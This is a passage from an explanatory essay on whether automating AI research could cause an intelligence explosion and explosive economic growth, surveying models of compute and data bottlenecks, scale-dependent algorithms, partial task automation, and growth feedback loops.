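### Getting more from the same chips

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, 0.7. At roughly that value, with equal weights, unlimited labour would speed up software progress about sixfold at most.

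Davidson (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, replied that such estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also reflect the number of workers but not the possibility of smarter or faster ones. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful, and automated researchers might do that in days. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which would put σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers.

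His case depends on what plentiful labour could do with a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson suggest, for example, that automated researchers could remove bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and study each result in far more depth than people have time for. They could also work on prompts and scaffolding, which need little computing power. Davidson adds that a company needs only one productive route to better AI, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every route.

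In the example of 1,000 experiments a month, better selection can at most make every experiment succeed. Efficiency gains avoid this limit because they allow more experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on such models. The number of experiments then grows with the number of automated researchers, even though the stock of chips stays the same.

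That reply works if researchers need experiments at a fixed level of ability, but not if they need experiments near the frontier. The company will use the better algorithms in its largest training run too, so a test that uses 1 percent as much compute as that run will still take the same amount of compute as before, and the company won't be able to run more of these tests.

Researchers might avoid the problem by learning from much smaller experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI accurately predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate only multiplies the number of experiments by a constant, which leaves σ and the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To avoid the problem, the ability would have to keep improving, so that automated researchers learned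 as much from a millionth of the compute as people learn from a thousandth.

Davidson also argues that past progress is evidence against the near-frontier version of the objection. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. His argument assumes that measured progress reflects new discoveries, but there is now evidence that much of it does not.

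### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model and changed one component at a time, such as its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model during training. Most of the innovations they tested this way improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, they improved it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain implied by multiplying the separate results. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

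They also made the comparison in Epoch AI's essay, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Extrapolating it to 2023 computing budgets, they now attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data contributes a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain. An earlier version of the study gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold for a period ending in 2025, and many summaries still repeat that figure.

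If larger computers alone can keep measured progress steady, then steady progress does not show that researchers could do without large experiments, which is a problem for Davidson's argument.

The study is also relevant to whether small experiments reliably predict results at larger scales. The transformer already had a clear advantage in the smallest tests, so a researcher with few chips would have picked the right design but badly underestimated its value. Small experiments were more misleading about how to balance model size and data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between the two, and it was wrong partly because they had derived it from small models. Their rule and the corrected one, published in 2022, give similar results at small scale but increasingly different ones as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that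 some algorithms do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, in which case a company with a fixed stock of chips might never discover them.

The study is also limited by its own small experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Its extrapolation to 2023 depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. The study does not cover reinforcement learning or reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since then.

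Cunningham and colleagues accept its central finding and show what it could do to a growth model. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where T is the compute used for training, so better algorithms can always make up for missing compute. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If T stays at 100, capability stops rising at 10,000, when A reaches 100, however much research the automated staff does.

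They also give the best reply to this. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. Nobody can tell from past data how much researchers would find if they looked for such methods, because the leading companies have had little reason to try.

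Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the earlier version's figures to a hypothetical freeze on the size of training runs. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew. At a constant 10^18 operations per run, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer. The notes also argue that scale dependence could make an intelligence explosion more likely. If each new level of computing power makes new algorithms worth finding, the past record is a weaker guide to the future, and automated researchers who start with much larger computers might find many algorithms that are out of reach today.

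I would put more weight on the first of these effects.

 It rests on measurements, however small the models, while the second depends on algorithms that nobody has found yet.

### The experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and they propose three kinds of experiment. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out how much software progress comes from better data. In another, a company would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. The third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

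They do not expect these experiments to resolve everything. Testing an innovation at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. A randomised trial that doubled a team's staff or its chips could show whether σ is nearer 0.5 or 2 under present conditions, but a company would still have to extrapolate from a twofold change to a 900-fold one.

By late 2026 researchers had carried out only parts of this programme. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs is a very small-scale experiment of the third kind. Nobody seems to have published results from a randomised trial of computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues were still asking for such a trial in September 2026, and suggest making it cheaper by using AI labour instead of human labour.

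The nearest thing to it is a July 2026 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as spending on them rose. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. This is evidence that adding more AI labour of the current kind quickly runs into limits. The experiment does not measure σ, because the spending covered both the agents and the chips for their experiments, and the published curve comes from a single run.

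### Data as a second bottleneck

Training data could limit progress in the same way as experimental compute. If capability depends on both algorithms and data, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below one, then the available data limits how far better algorithms can raise capability. A million automated researchers would not get past that limit unless they could also produce more data.

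The evidence is mixed on how much algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 study against the idea that much of it is. The study argues that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older collections of web text are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain.

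The kind of data also matters. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of web text probably gives a one-time boost, whereas AI systems might help build the practice tasks used in later stages of training. These tasks are easiest to build where a computer can check the answer, as in programming. An automated laboratory might therefore produce plenty of data for improving its own algorithms but too little for training its models in medicine or management.

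## When only some research tasks are automated

People can also be the scarce input. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that these systems cannot yet design and build their own successors. Until they can, people must still do some of the research, which limits how fast it can proceed.

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten hours, and AI learns to do nine of those hours' work instantly. The researcher now spends one hour on each project and finishes ten times as many. A faster or cheaper AI wouldn't increase output further, because each project still takes an hour of the researcher's time. If AI then learns to do half of that hour's work, output doubles to twenty times the original. Automating 95 percent of the work instead of 90 therefore raises output as much as doubling the human staff would.

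Aghion and colleagues built this logic into their 2017 growth model. Output comes from many tasks; people do some and machines do others. The tasks complement one another, which the model represents by applying the CES formula, with an elasticity below one, to tasks instead of to labour and computing power. The economist William Baumol described the consequence in 1967 as a "cost disease". Sectors that improve quickly, such as agriculture, shrink as a share of the economy, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve.

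In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Output grows at a steady rate, even once machines do nearly everything. People still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential. Aghion and colleagues conclude that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when machines also help to produce ideas.

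### Weak links in the historical record

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these essential, slowly improving tasks "weak links" and try to measure how much they have mattered. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because computing power has grown enormously since 2000 while the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If computers could easily replace everything else, that share should have risen.

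They imagine that AI does all the cognitive work in the economy, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. Output rises by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, but more than triples if it is 0.75.

For the historical estimates, they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. That gap is less surprising given that a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

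The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving. The switch itself brings no gain, because a firm makes it when the machine and the worker cost the same. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, but had improved at them just as fast, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

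The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If the AI tool overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, which removes most of the support for the figure. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the lost growth comes to 134 percent of the total, which would mean that productivity had fallen.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which automation also speeds up research. They treat their two versions as extremes.

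| | AI continues past trends | All machines improve as fast as computers did |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks passing to machines each year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income compared with trend | 13% higher in 2060 | infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the first version, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever. The paper is marked as preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a version in which an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, discusses one in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but expects automation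 to come sooner and growth therefore to reach at least 30 percent.

Coey traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of research, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks.

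The last few tasks would also become the most rewarding ones to automate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that if a machine can do a job at any cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. If millions of automated researchers in an AI laboratory had to wait for a few hundred people, the incentive to automate those people's work would be enormous. The history of automation on farms and in car factories may therefore be a poor guide to how fast AI takes over AI research, and it is better to estimate that speed directly.

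### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli does this by applying the task model to AI research itself. A laboratory has a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of chips, K, for running automated researchers. Better technology helps in two ways:

- *capability*, α (alpha), is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all;
- *efficiency*, ν (nu), is the output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do.

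Efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips gives X, the supply of automated labour, counted in researchers. Both improvements depend on the level of technology A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c × A^η

When A rises by 1 percent, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls by μ percent, and efficiency rises by η percent. The term c is a constant. The human-only share never reaches zero.

Two limits apply to research effort R:

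R ≤ L + X

R ≤ L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The upper line caps research effort at the total number of researchers, human and automated. The lower line gives the cap that human-only tasks impose, however many automated researchers there are.

At half automation, this ceiling is about six times what the human staff could do alone. People move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which doubles the labour on each. The abundance of automated work also partly makes up for the scarcity of human work, which contributes another factor of about three. At 90 percent automation, the two factors are 10 and about 37, so the ceiling is about 370 times. If σ were zero, only the reallocation of people would count, and the ceiling would be tenfold, as in the ten-hour project.

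The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to different laboratories. Each entry is total research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| Automated researchers per human | 50% of tasks automated | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

A laboratory that improves only efficiency moves down a column of the table. At 50 percent automation, it gains almost nothing after the first hundred automated researchers per person, because the remaining tasks still depend on the same people. If it improves only capability, it moves along a row. With ten automated researchers per person, going from 90 to 99 percent automation makes no difference, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only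 they can add automated researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both. With λ as the parallelisation penalty and β as the rate at which ideas get harder to find, the conditions are

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the supply of automated researchers must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by tasks only humans can do. If either falls short, it eventually slows growth, however fast the other improves. The efficiency condition is r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI systems instead of training them. The capability condition replaces the assumption that AI already does all the research.

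### From task lengths to an automated share

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. In continuous terms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the returns are 1.07.

The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023, the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

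He turns the horizon into an automated share in four steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long an expert needs for them.
2. Assume that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon, h, and none that is longer.
3. Weight the tasks by working time, so that the human-only share is the share of all hours spent on tasks longer than h.
4. Assume that this share follows a Pareto tail, meaning that it falls in proportion to h^(−k) for some constant k.

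With his estimate of k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. If people do 40 percent of the work today, one doubling leaves them with 16 percent, and a second leaves them with between 6 and 7 percent.

Larger computers contributed to the growth in time horizons, so Tadepalli counts only the 46 percent that he attributes to software. The capability returns are then

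r_C = (k × software's share × growth of the horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

With his inputs of 1.31, 0.46, 1.93, 0.61 and 0.86, this comes to about 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the human ceiling about 11-fold, though a twofold increase would be enough.

On the same figures, software progress alone would shrink the human-only share of AI research by almost 70 percent a year. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, machines take over less than 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. This difference explains much of the gap between the two forecasts.

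To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli draws his six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published estimates.

| | Central estimate | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the central estimate because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37 percent, only the capability condition in 7 percent, and both in another 7 percent.

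The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on data about past AI development, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

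Tadepalli's figure for efficiency progress averages four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, which alone gives an efficiency return of 1.36. The other half is split equally among training costs for language models (1.15), training costs for image recognition (1.07), and the part of past progress that did not depend on larger computers (0.10). If the laboratory's computing power stopped growing, the last estimate might be the most relevant, and the averaging hides how much depends on it.

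### Fifteen tasks and a long tail

The capability estimate looks more reliable, but it is based on very few observations. Tadepalli fits the Pareto tail to the 15 tasks in his sample that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. The fit also has to hold for research that takes weeks or months, because people will still be doing that work once AI has taken over the shorter tasks.

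The choice of four hours also matters. The table shows the values of k he gets from different samples and what each would imply for the capability returns if his other inputs stayed the same. The last column uses Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity.

| Sample | k | Remaining work automated per doubling of the horizon | r_C at σ = 0.61 | r_C at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over one hour | 0.52 | 30% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
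| METR tasks over two hours | 0.73 | 40% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| METR tasks over four hours | 1.31 | 60% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Programmers' own tasks over four hours | 1.87 | 73% | 4.9 | 2.7 |

The higher values of k probably overstate how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, because researchers excluded some long tasks from both samples. METR stopped some of its longest tests after eight hours, and most of its tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more have no measured time. Researchers asked the programmers in the last row for tasks of at most two hours. Still, the capability returns stay above one in every row at Tadepalli's elasticity. They fall below one only when k and σ are both low.

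They would also stay above two using the slower growth of time horizons since 2019 instead of the growth since 2023. The faster rate seems the better guide, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that METR's trend became 40 percent faster in October 2024.

A more serious doubt is whether difficulty can be measured on a single scale. The calculation assumes that a model able to do eight-hour tasks can do every one-hour task. But choosing which of two experiments to run may take an experienced researcher one minute and still be beyond a model that can complete day-long software tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as one reason human labour might hold research back.

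METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. Most have a clear goal and automatic scoring, and the average task has about three of the 16 features that METR lists as making work messy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues more generally that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, July 2026) reports a failure on the kind of task that such benchmarks tend to leave out.

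Suppose that 5 percent of research work consists of judgements that longer time horizons never help with. The automated share then stops at 95 percent, and an explosion in the strict sense is impossible. Research effort could still rise to at most about 2,200 times human effort at σ = 0.61, 72 times at σ = 0.3 and 20 times at σ = 0. Even a 20-fold increase would allow a dramatic burst of progress, if the laboratory had enough automated researchers to approach that limit.

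Automated researchers would also need enough chips to test their ideas, but Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the researchers. He describes his paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. If research requires experiments near the frontier, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, progress could stall even if both of Tadepalli's conditions hold. A milder correction, counting experimental compute as part of research input, is enough to change the central result. The growth rate of that input becomes 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

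Other possibilities that the model omits would make an explosion more likely. AI systems might become much better than any person at choosing research directions, but the model can represent this only as AI doing a task more cheaply that people already do. It also cannot represent the full automation of research, which some forecasters expect within a few years.

### Discoveries out of reach

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) question the task model's assumption that the same tasks recur in every project. Under that assumption, once AI can write code, it speeds up all later research. They instead treat discoveries as apples on a tree, each of which can be picked only once. Robots, which represent AI, are cheap and plentiful but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree.

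Let h now stand for the share of the apples within the robots' reach, H and M for spending on humans and machines, and a and b for the rates at which that spending finds apples. The share left on the tree is

h × e^(−aH − bM) + (1 − h) × e^(−aH)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones. However large M becomes, it shrinks only the first term.

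Suppose robots can reach 40 percent of the tree, and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Robots can pick the remaining low apples, which cuts the share left on the tree from 50 percent to 30. Adding more robots after that achieves nothing. If people then put in as much effort as they did to pick the first half, they halve what is left, from 30 percent to 15. The robots have moved progress forward once without changing the rate at which people make it.

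This explains how an AI agent can match a human researcher for a week even though two agents cannot match two researchers: the first agent has already taken the easy gains. Cunningham and Shetty put the reach of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, which suggests that the evidence leaves the figure quite uncertain.

Some of that evidence comes from public attempts to train small language models faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on his training code for about two days in March 2026. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11 percent. In a public contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, an optimiser invented by people cut the time by 21 percent, while the two AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1 percent each.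 METR's July experiment on NanoGPT, in which AI agents soon stalled, also fits the pattern they predict.

The pattern fits, but these are small problems that people had already worked hard on, and more capable models have appeared since the spring. The apple-picking model also leaves out how AI helps human researchers, which the task model handles better. In real laboratories, AI probably both takes over recurring work such as coding and uses up the easier discoveries.

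Tadepalli objects that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant and so ignore efficiency, the obstacle he considers most likely. In their model, cheaper agents would make little difference because they could still find only the same improvements. Progress sustains itself without people if each doubling of the agents' time horizon lets them find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether this happens depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond the agents' current reach, which nobody has measured.

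The two economic models imply different patterns of progress. If discoveries are like apples, progress on a given problem should jump when a better AI model is released and then return to its old pace. If AI takes over recurring tasks, the faster pace should last. Cunningham and Shetty warn that total progress would look smooth in either case because new AI models are released so often. Telling the two apart therefore requires records of individual research problems over several model generations.

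## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

An explosion in AI software need not lead to explosive economic growth, because most output also requires machines, buildings and people whose work AI cannot do. Better algorithms cannot build houses or nurse patients by themselves. An AI company might make its software a thousand times more efficient in a year while the rest of the economy grew at its usual 2 or 3 percent.

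The wider economy can also contribute to an intelligence explosion. Software-only models hold the stock of chips fixed, but a company with better AI earns more money, which it can spend on chips and research. AI systems can also help design better chips. Davidson and colleagues combine these effects in one growth model and derive the condition for explosive growth, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

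### Spillovers and spending

In the model, research fields form a network, and advances in one field make research in others more productive. The relevant fields are software, hardware and general research, which covers all other technology. If chip designers double the computing power of a chip, the same number of chips can run twice as many automated researchers, who can then work on software, the next chip or anything else.

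Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can accelerate it together. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises the flow of new discoveries by 0.5 percent in its own field and 0.6 percent in the other. If only software improved, its flow of discoveries would grow more slowly than its level, so its growth rate would fall. If both improve by 1 percent, each flow of discoveries rises by 1.1 percent, so both growth rates rise. For a larger network, economists arrange these percentages in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an improvement, is above one.

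Money creates a further feedback loop. More capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and research, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could in principle cause an acceleration without new algorithms, by paying for more training compute. Growth also generates data, which can have the same effect.

They add that "output" can mean either a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. For a company, the loop is clearly already running. That is only weak evidence about the whole economy, because one company can buy more chips without much affecting their price, whereas the world has to build more chip factories.

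The technological and economic loops strengthen each other. If higher revenue doubles a company's spending on chips while research doubles the computing power each dollar buys, the company gets four times as much computing power.

### Adding up the feedback

With these three research fields, growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(s × β_A) > 1

where

- f_Y is the share of tasks that AI does in producing ordinary goods and services;
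- f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares it does in software, hardware and general research;
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field;
- s is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which is near 0.6.

To see where the terms come from, suppose effective computing power (the number of chips times hardware quality times software quality) rises by 1 percent.

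- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent, because AI does that share of the tasks. The extra effort eventually raises software efficiency by f_S/β_S percent.
- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives a gain of f_H/β_H percent.
- In general research, technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. This raises output, and firms invest part of the extra output in machines, which raises output again. With a labour share of 0.6, the total gain is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times the original one.
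- In ordinary production, output rises by f_Y percent. Labour accounts for only 60 percent of production, which reduces the gain, but reinvestment makes up the difference exactly.

If spending on chips grows as fast as output, all four gains add to effective computing power. When they total more than 1 percent, each cycle through the loops produces a larger gain than the last.

Davidson and colleagues set β_S at 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1. These values imply very different research burdens. To keep progress at a constant rate while technology doubles, research effort has to double in software and rise by only 15 percent in hardware, but in general research it has to rise more than eightfold. The condition becomes

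f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

If AI does the same share f of the tasks in each of the four areas, the left side is 7.54f, which passes one when f is about 13 percent. The next table gives this threshold and others, assuming no automation outside the areas named.

| Where AI does an equal share of tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Production and all research | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
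| Hardware research only | 20% |
| Everything except hardware research | 39% |
| Production and general research | 65% |
| Software research only | even 100% only reaches the threshold |
| Production only | even 100% only reaches the threshold |
| General research only | even 100% is too little |

For software research alone, full automation reduces the condition for explosive growth to r > 1, and a β_S of one puts r exactly at that threshold. Fully automating general research has about half the effect needed for explosive growth, because ideas there get harder to find so quickly.

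### How much depends on chips

The thresholds are low mostly because hardware research counts five times as much as software research. A β_H of 0.2 implies a return of 5, below the estimate of 7 that Eth and Davidson thought might be too high. Returns could fall further as chip makers approach physical limits. The table shows how the thresholds change if the difficulty of finding ideas for better chips rises faster than the model assumes.

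| β_H | Return to hardware research (1/β_H) | Threshold, all areas | Threshold, software and hardware research | Threshold, hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% | out of reach |

Explosive growth remains possible in every row, but it requires far more automation if chip research is no easier than software research. The value of β_A matters much less, since lowering it from 3.1 to 1 reduces the threshold for equal automation only from 13 to 12 percent.

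The thresholds are also hard to reconcile with history. Software has laid out most of the transistors on new chips for decades. If that counts as automation, chip research may have passed 20 percent automation long ago, yet growth did not explode. A likely reason is that chip designers still had to do everything the software could not, and their work limited overall progress. The base case leaves out such bottlenecks. In its formula, a 1 percent rise in effective computing power always raises research effort by f percent, however scarce human work has become.

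The condition also assumes that spending on chips rises one-for-one with output. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar assumption about computing power and data in their version, which needs five more elasticities than the model of the laboratory alone. One of these measures how much a gain in AI capability raises economic output. They expect the feedback loops through the wider economy to be slower than the loop inside a laboratory, and leave them out of their calibration.

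### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in the other sectors, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite.

The formula shows why even a little automation outside software research matters. Software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum. Five percent automation elsewhere adds 0.25 through hardware research, 0.05 through production and 0.03 through general research, for a total of 1.33. About three quarters of the excess over 1 comes from automating 5% of hardware research.

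That excess leaves some room for error about software. The sum stays above one as long as the return to software research, 1/β_S, is more than about 0.67. If β_H were 1 instead of 0.2, the return would have to exceed 0.87. Most central estimates of r are above both thresholds, although many of their ranges extend below them. The simulation's qualitative result thus depends less on hardware than the thresholds do, but its six-year figure also depends on how fast each field was progressing at the start.

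The simulation assumes that software research is automated, so its six-year figure does not predict a calendar date. The condition for explosive growth is even less informative about timing. Suppose an economy grows by 3 percent a year, and each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 7 percent, from 3 percent to 3.2 percent and so on. This growth is explosive by definition, but output would take more than three centuries to become infinite.

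In an extension of the model that includes bottlenecks, Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds if tasks are automated fast enough. In an extreme case where no task can substitute for another, a workforce that still does half the tasks can at most double its output by using AI. This limit rises by about 7 percent a year if people's share of the tasks halves every ten years, and doubles annually if the share halves every year. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving has to come sooner than the one before.

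This is the weak-links problem applied to the whole economy, and it makes the share of tasks AI can do today much less informative than how fast that share is rising. Jones and Tonetti's figures for how fast it is rising across the economy are far lower than Tadepalli's for AI research.

### Fast algorithms, slow output

AI might also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help researchers find better algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate regardless of how broad capabilities change.

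Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in efficiency, and whether that gain shrinks as efficiency rises. The condition is

(strength of the loop for algorithmic efficiency) + (percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1 percent) > 1

The pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from a 1 percent gain in efficiency. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency lowers the pass-through by 0.3 percent. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 gives 0.9, which is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows. By the time efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing half as fast.

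Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. A shortage of training data could hold AI back in work such as medicine and management.

The division is much cleaner in the model than it would be in practice. They expect that a narrow acceleration might extend to other tasks where answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. It would affect the economy, but very unevenly, and its results might eventually spill over into other work. They also argue that efficiency gains have so far translated into measured capabilities at a roughly constant rate. This is only weak evidence against the narrow scenario, because capability benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to score.

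Even broadly capable AI raises output only when people use it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to yearly growth over a decade. The essay attributes the gap partly to disagreement over regulation, licensing, legal liability and the slow process of fitting new tools into existing organisations. For example, it describes medical imaging AI that is more accurate than most radiologists but still needs regulators' approval and inclusion in insurers' payment rules. When the essay appeared in May 2026, official US data showed that fewer than 10 percent of businesses in most sectors had adopted AI.

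Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise growth. Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, because he thinks it will master only tasks with clear measures of success. In Anton Korinek's most dramatic scenarios, annual growth reaches 18 percent because AI keeps moving up to harder tasks. On an annual basis, the gap is about 250-fold. AI Frontiers puts it at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate.

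Slow adoption of AI by customers would not necessarily stop an intelligence explosion inside a lab, because the lab can use its own systems immediately. But it would weaken the economic feedback loop, because labs would have less revenue to spend on chips.

### The case for broad automation

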